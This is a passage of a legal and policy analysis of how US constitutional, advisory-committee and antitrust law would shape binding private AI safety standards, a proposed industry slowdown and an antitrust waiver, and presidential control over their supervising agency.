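The courts have not decided that every binding arrangement needs all of these. FERC, the grid regulator, can return a standard and order changes but cannot rewrite it. That may well be enough, because FERC can refuse a standard on grounds of policy. The Fifth Circuit explained that the original racing law was defective because the FTC could not second-guess the authority, and a full power of refusal would seem to fix that. But the courts upheld the amended law because the FTC could rewrite the rules, so Congress would take some legal risk if it gave an AI supervisor only the power to approve standards or return them.

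The safest law for a compulsory standard gives an agency the power to overrule the standards body's experts, so they would not have the last word on tests. Congress could make that power harder to abuse by requiring the agency to give public notice, explain its reasons in writing and give some weight to the body's technical judgement, but it could not safely remove the power.

### Where the challenges to FINRA stand

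FINRA's rule-making has survived legal challenges so far, and the courts in the horse-racing cases treated the SEC's power over it as the model for a valid law. FINRA's disciplinary power is more open to challenge. FINRA wanted to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through a fast procedure, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion would have ended Alpine's business at once. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, and barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed.

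The ruling was preliminary and narrow. It let FINRA's own hearing continue, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2025. The SEC also has stronger tools over FINRA than the FTC has over the racing authority. It can relieve FINRA of responsibility for enforcing particular rules, or suspend or revoke FINRA's registration. A Supreme Court decision against the racing authority would therefore weaken FINRA's legal position but would not necessarily defeat it.

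An AI version of FINRA could avoid the problem in Alpine by delaying its most damaging penalties. If failing a test would keep a model off the market, for instance, the developer would need a quick appeal to the supervising agency before the ban took effect. That delay would be unsafe if the model were dangerous. In that case, the agency could issue its own short-term emergency order, so that a government official would be responsible for the immediate ban.

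### Who must appoint the members

Another challenge to the racing authority could matter more to standards bodies. Under the Constitution, the president appoints "officers of the United States" with the Senate's approval. For lesser officers, Congress may instead give the choice to the president alone, a department head or a court. Private people chose the authority's directors. The Fifth Circuit saw no violation because the authority is a private company, but the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the directors are officers because they hold continuing posts and write binding federal rules, even if their employer is private. Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the court's cases, estimated a 28 per cent chance that the justices would take up this question, about seven times the usual rate.

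If Cato's argument won, a private foundation could no longer choose the members of a body whose standards bound companies directly. Government appointment also has a legal drawback, because it can make a body part of the government for the purposes of constitutional rights. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the Supreme Court held that this is true of a corporation if a special law created it to pursue government aims and the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Congress called the board that oversees American auditors a private non-profit in 2002, but the SEC appoints its members, and when a case about the board reached the Supreme Court in 2010, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

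Cato's argument would apply less strongly to FASB, the American accounting board. FASB writes standards that the SEC chooses to recognise, and it cannot punish a company for ignoring them.

### Fixed editions and future versions

An agency can make a private standard compulsory without supervising the body that wrote it. It reads the finished text, consults the public and adopts that edition as its own rule. The body can still publish new editions, but they bind nobody until the agency adopts them too. Under federal publication rules, a regulation that refers to a private standard covers only the edition that the agency has approved.

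A law that automatically adopts every future edition of a standard gives the body that writes it much more power than a law that names one edition. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law told doctors to measure injuries using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. The guide was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law in 1996. A doctor later used the sixth to find that Mary Ann Protz, who had hurt her knee at work, was 10 per cent impaired. Her employer then sought to reduce her status to partial disability, for which benefits end after 500 weeks. In 2017 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck the provision down because it let the association change the formula however and as often as it liked. The legislature passed a new law in 2018 that named the sixth edition, and the courts upheld it.

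*Protz* rests on Pennsylvania's constitution, and some other states' courts are more lenient. But the case shows how the two methods differ, because the same private text was invalid under one and valid under the other.

Hassabis wants to update AI tests about every quarter at first, but an ordinary federal rule often takes more than a year. An agency that had to put each edition through full rulemaking would always be enforcing old tests. It could instead write the safety goal into its rule and accept particular tests as ways of meeting it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for small aeroplanes. Officials would then need only a short review to accept a new edition. The standards body would keep complete control of its text, while the agency would decide which tests counted under the law. This approach probably leaves the body freer than any other lawful way to make a private standard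 matter.

European law has limited delegation since *Meroni* (1958), when the Court of Justice objected to the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community letting two private bodies run a scheme to equalise scrap metal prices. Under the ruling, an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers that it can strictly supervise, not wide discretion to make policy. The Court relaxed the doctrine for EU agencies in 2014, when it let the securities regulator ban short selling in emergencies under detailed conditions. Nobody has settled how *Meroni* applies to harmonised standards. The Commission can argue that it delegates nothing, since companies may comply by another method and the Commission decides whether to cite each standard. The rulings that treat cited standards as part of EU law weaken that argument and give the Commission another reason to check the standards'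 content closely.

### When a group of advisers becomes a public committee

A government that only wants advice faces a different law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice, if they include anyone who is not a federal employee. An agency with such a group must:

- publish a charter that states the group's purpose;
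- balance the viewpoints of its members, and guard against undue influence from special interests or from whoever appointed them;
- have a federal official approve each agenda and attend every meeting;
- announce meetings in advance, open them to the public and release the papers, with exceptions for matters such as classified information and trade secrets.

In 1989 the Supreme Court gave the word "utilized" a narrow reading, since it could otherwise cover almost any outside body that an agency consults. The Court held that the Act did not apply to an American Bar Association committee, even though the Justice Department regularly asked the committee to rate possible judges. Lower courts have since asked whether an agency actually manages or controls the group. In 1999, for instance, an appeals court held that the Act did not cover a panel on the health risks of benzene, because a contractor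 had selected and run it for the Environmental Protection Agency.

A private standards committee therefore does not become a public one when an official joins it. The Act would very likely apply if the official instead picked a dozen engineers, set their agenda and asked for a joint recommendation on how much hacking ability is too much. It would not apply if the official asked each engineer for an individual opinion, even with all of them in the room.

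An agency that violates the Act can be barred from using the resulting work. In 1994 a federal appeals court stopped the Fish and Wildlife Service from using a scientific report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, because the service had ignored the Act when it convened the authors.

This law gives officials a good reason not to run a standards group, which helps the group stay independent. But it also means that a group that companies control can be more secretive than one that the government controls. The president's science advisers, whom the Super Intelligence Force asked for a report on AI risks, work under the Act. The six companies in the White House Accord probably do not, as long as they write standards for themselves and officials do not manage their meetings. Even if officials did take over, the force's chairman might avoid the Act. He is the Director of National Intelligence,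 who can exempt his office's advisory committees for national security reasons, though it is unclear whether that exemption would cover a group that several agencies used.

### Liability for rigged standards

Companies that write standards together must also obey competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a business that proves it was harmed can collect three times its losses. Courts usually accept standards because they make products safer or more compatible, but courts become suspicious when competitors use the process to shut someone out.

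In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for a scheme against a small company called Hydrolevel. The society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but it was liable because the men involved had used its authority. In the early 1970s Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. An executive at its main competitor was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question about devices with such a delay, which the competitor sent to the subcommittee. The subcommittee's chairman wrote an answer suggesting that these devices were unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff showed it to customers.

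An AI standards body could make the same mistake when it writes a letter explaining what counts as a pass. It should not let employees of a developer's competitors take part in decisions about that developer's model.

In the second leading case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that this amounted to lobbying governments, which the law protects. The Court disagreed because people with a financial interest had made the decision in a private association, even though the companies had broken none of the association's rules.

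After cases like these, Congress passed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act in 2004. Courts must now weigh a standards body's benefits against its harms before ruling its work illegal, and a body that notifies the authorities of its activities is liable only for actual damages, not triple. The Act does not protect the companies that take part. It also covers only bodies that have open, balanced procedures, decide by consensus and allow appeals, so an authority that three laboratories ran for themselves would probably not qualify. The law thus gives standards bodies a reason to adopt several safeguards against capture.

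### Why immunity needs active supervision

Full immunity is harder to get. American states can replace competition with regulation, and people who carry out a state's policy may then be exempt from federal competition law. North Carolina had given its dental board the power to regulate dentistry, and practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats. When other businesses began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent them at least 47 letters ordering them to stop.

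In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be a participant in the market. The "mere potential" for supervision is not enough.

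The test for granting a state board immunity is stricter than the constitutional test in one respect. Courts consider what the board's supervisor has actually done, whereas under the private nondelegation doctrine they mainly consider what the supervisor could do. An agency that approved every AI standard without reading it might therefore satisfy the Constitution but still leave the standards' developers open to a lawsuit.

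The dental case concerns state regulation, but federal supervision has worked similarly. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could fix its members' commissions without breaking competition law, because Congress had given the SEC direct power over the rates and the SEC had used it for years.

### The request for a waiver

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he wanted outside evaluators with permanent access, common safety standards among the leading laboratories, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

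Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption. He argued that the rules would protect them from new competitors and the exemption would make this worse. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", so he had some reason to think that weakening it would harm the public.

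The companies disagreed about what they needed. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had sought a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, which sounds very different from Amodei's narrow one. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because the legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do.

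| Agreement | Likely legal risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Share details of attacks and escaped AI agents | Low | Leaving out prices, customers and product plans |
| Test one another's released models | Fairly low | Clear limits on how each company may use the results |
| Write common safety tests | Moderate | An open, balanced process, with no boycott of companies that decline |
| Delay releases or slow development together | High | An exemption from Congress, or close federal supervision |

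Several experts pointed out that the competition authorities had already accepted sharing cybersecurity information in a 2014 statement. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models. A joint slowdown carries more legal risk because it limits what competitors offer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. It held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI laboratories that slowed down together because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument, even if they were right about the danger.

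An FTC waiver would also give them only partial protection, because the agency's promise not to sue would not bind a state or a private competitor. Only Congress can remove those claims, and it has already provided one possible route in section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The president may use that section to arrange voluntary agreements between companies when national defence is threatened, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency did so for medical supplies in 2020. Companies that keep to the agreement gain a defence against competition claims. In exchange, officials chair the meetings that develop the agreement, and the attorney general must find that a less restrictive one would not work. These activities are also exempt from the advisory committee law.

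Such an agreement could answer part of Ferguson's objection, because officials would see what the companies were doing and could end it. It would also give the government much more control over the discussion than the White House Accord does, so a laboratory that wants permission to slow down with its competitors would have to give up some independence to get it.

### A supervisor who answers to the president

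All these arrangements need a supervisor, and many people want it to be independent of politics. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made such independence much harder to secure. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC because their service did not fit his priorities, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June the Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

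The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people using it. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses, decides cases and sues in court, all of which count as executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that the ruling would unsettle more than a century of practice.

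Gadinis takes the ruling to cover every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), since the Court decided only the FTC's case, but it considers similar removal protections at dozens of agencies, including FERC, to be on "precarious legal footing". On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

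Together, *Slaughter* and the private delegation cases expose binding private standards to presidential pressure. The delegation cases require an agency to have the final say over any private standard that binds, and *Slaughter* requires that the president be able to dismiss the leaders of an agency with that power. A president who dislikes a horse-racing rule can now dismiss FTC commissioners who refuse to change it, and could do the same to the officials supervising an AI test that a favoured company's model had failed. The president would still have to work through the agency, which must follow public procedures and defend its decision in court.

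Congress can make sudden changes more difficult. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a commission to have a minimum number of members present before it acts, or to pass decisions by a supermajority that needs support from the minority party. These rules would work against a president who dismissed opponents and left their seats empty, because the agency could then do nothing. But they could also stop the agency from approving urgent new tests. For AI, Congress would have to decide in advance whether, during a deadlock, the old tests stayed in force or the standards body could update them.

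The ruling left room for independence where an agency has no power over private parties. The Supreme Court did not define the outer limits of executive power, and it acknowledged that some federal offices may not hold any executive power. A federal institute that only researched tests and published results might keep leaders who are protected from removal, although no court has confirmed this. It would lose its case for that protection if Congress let it block a model's release.
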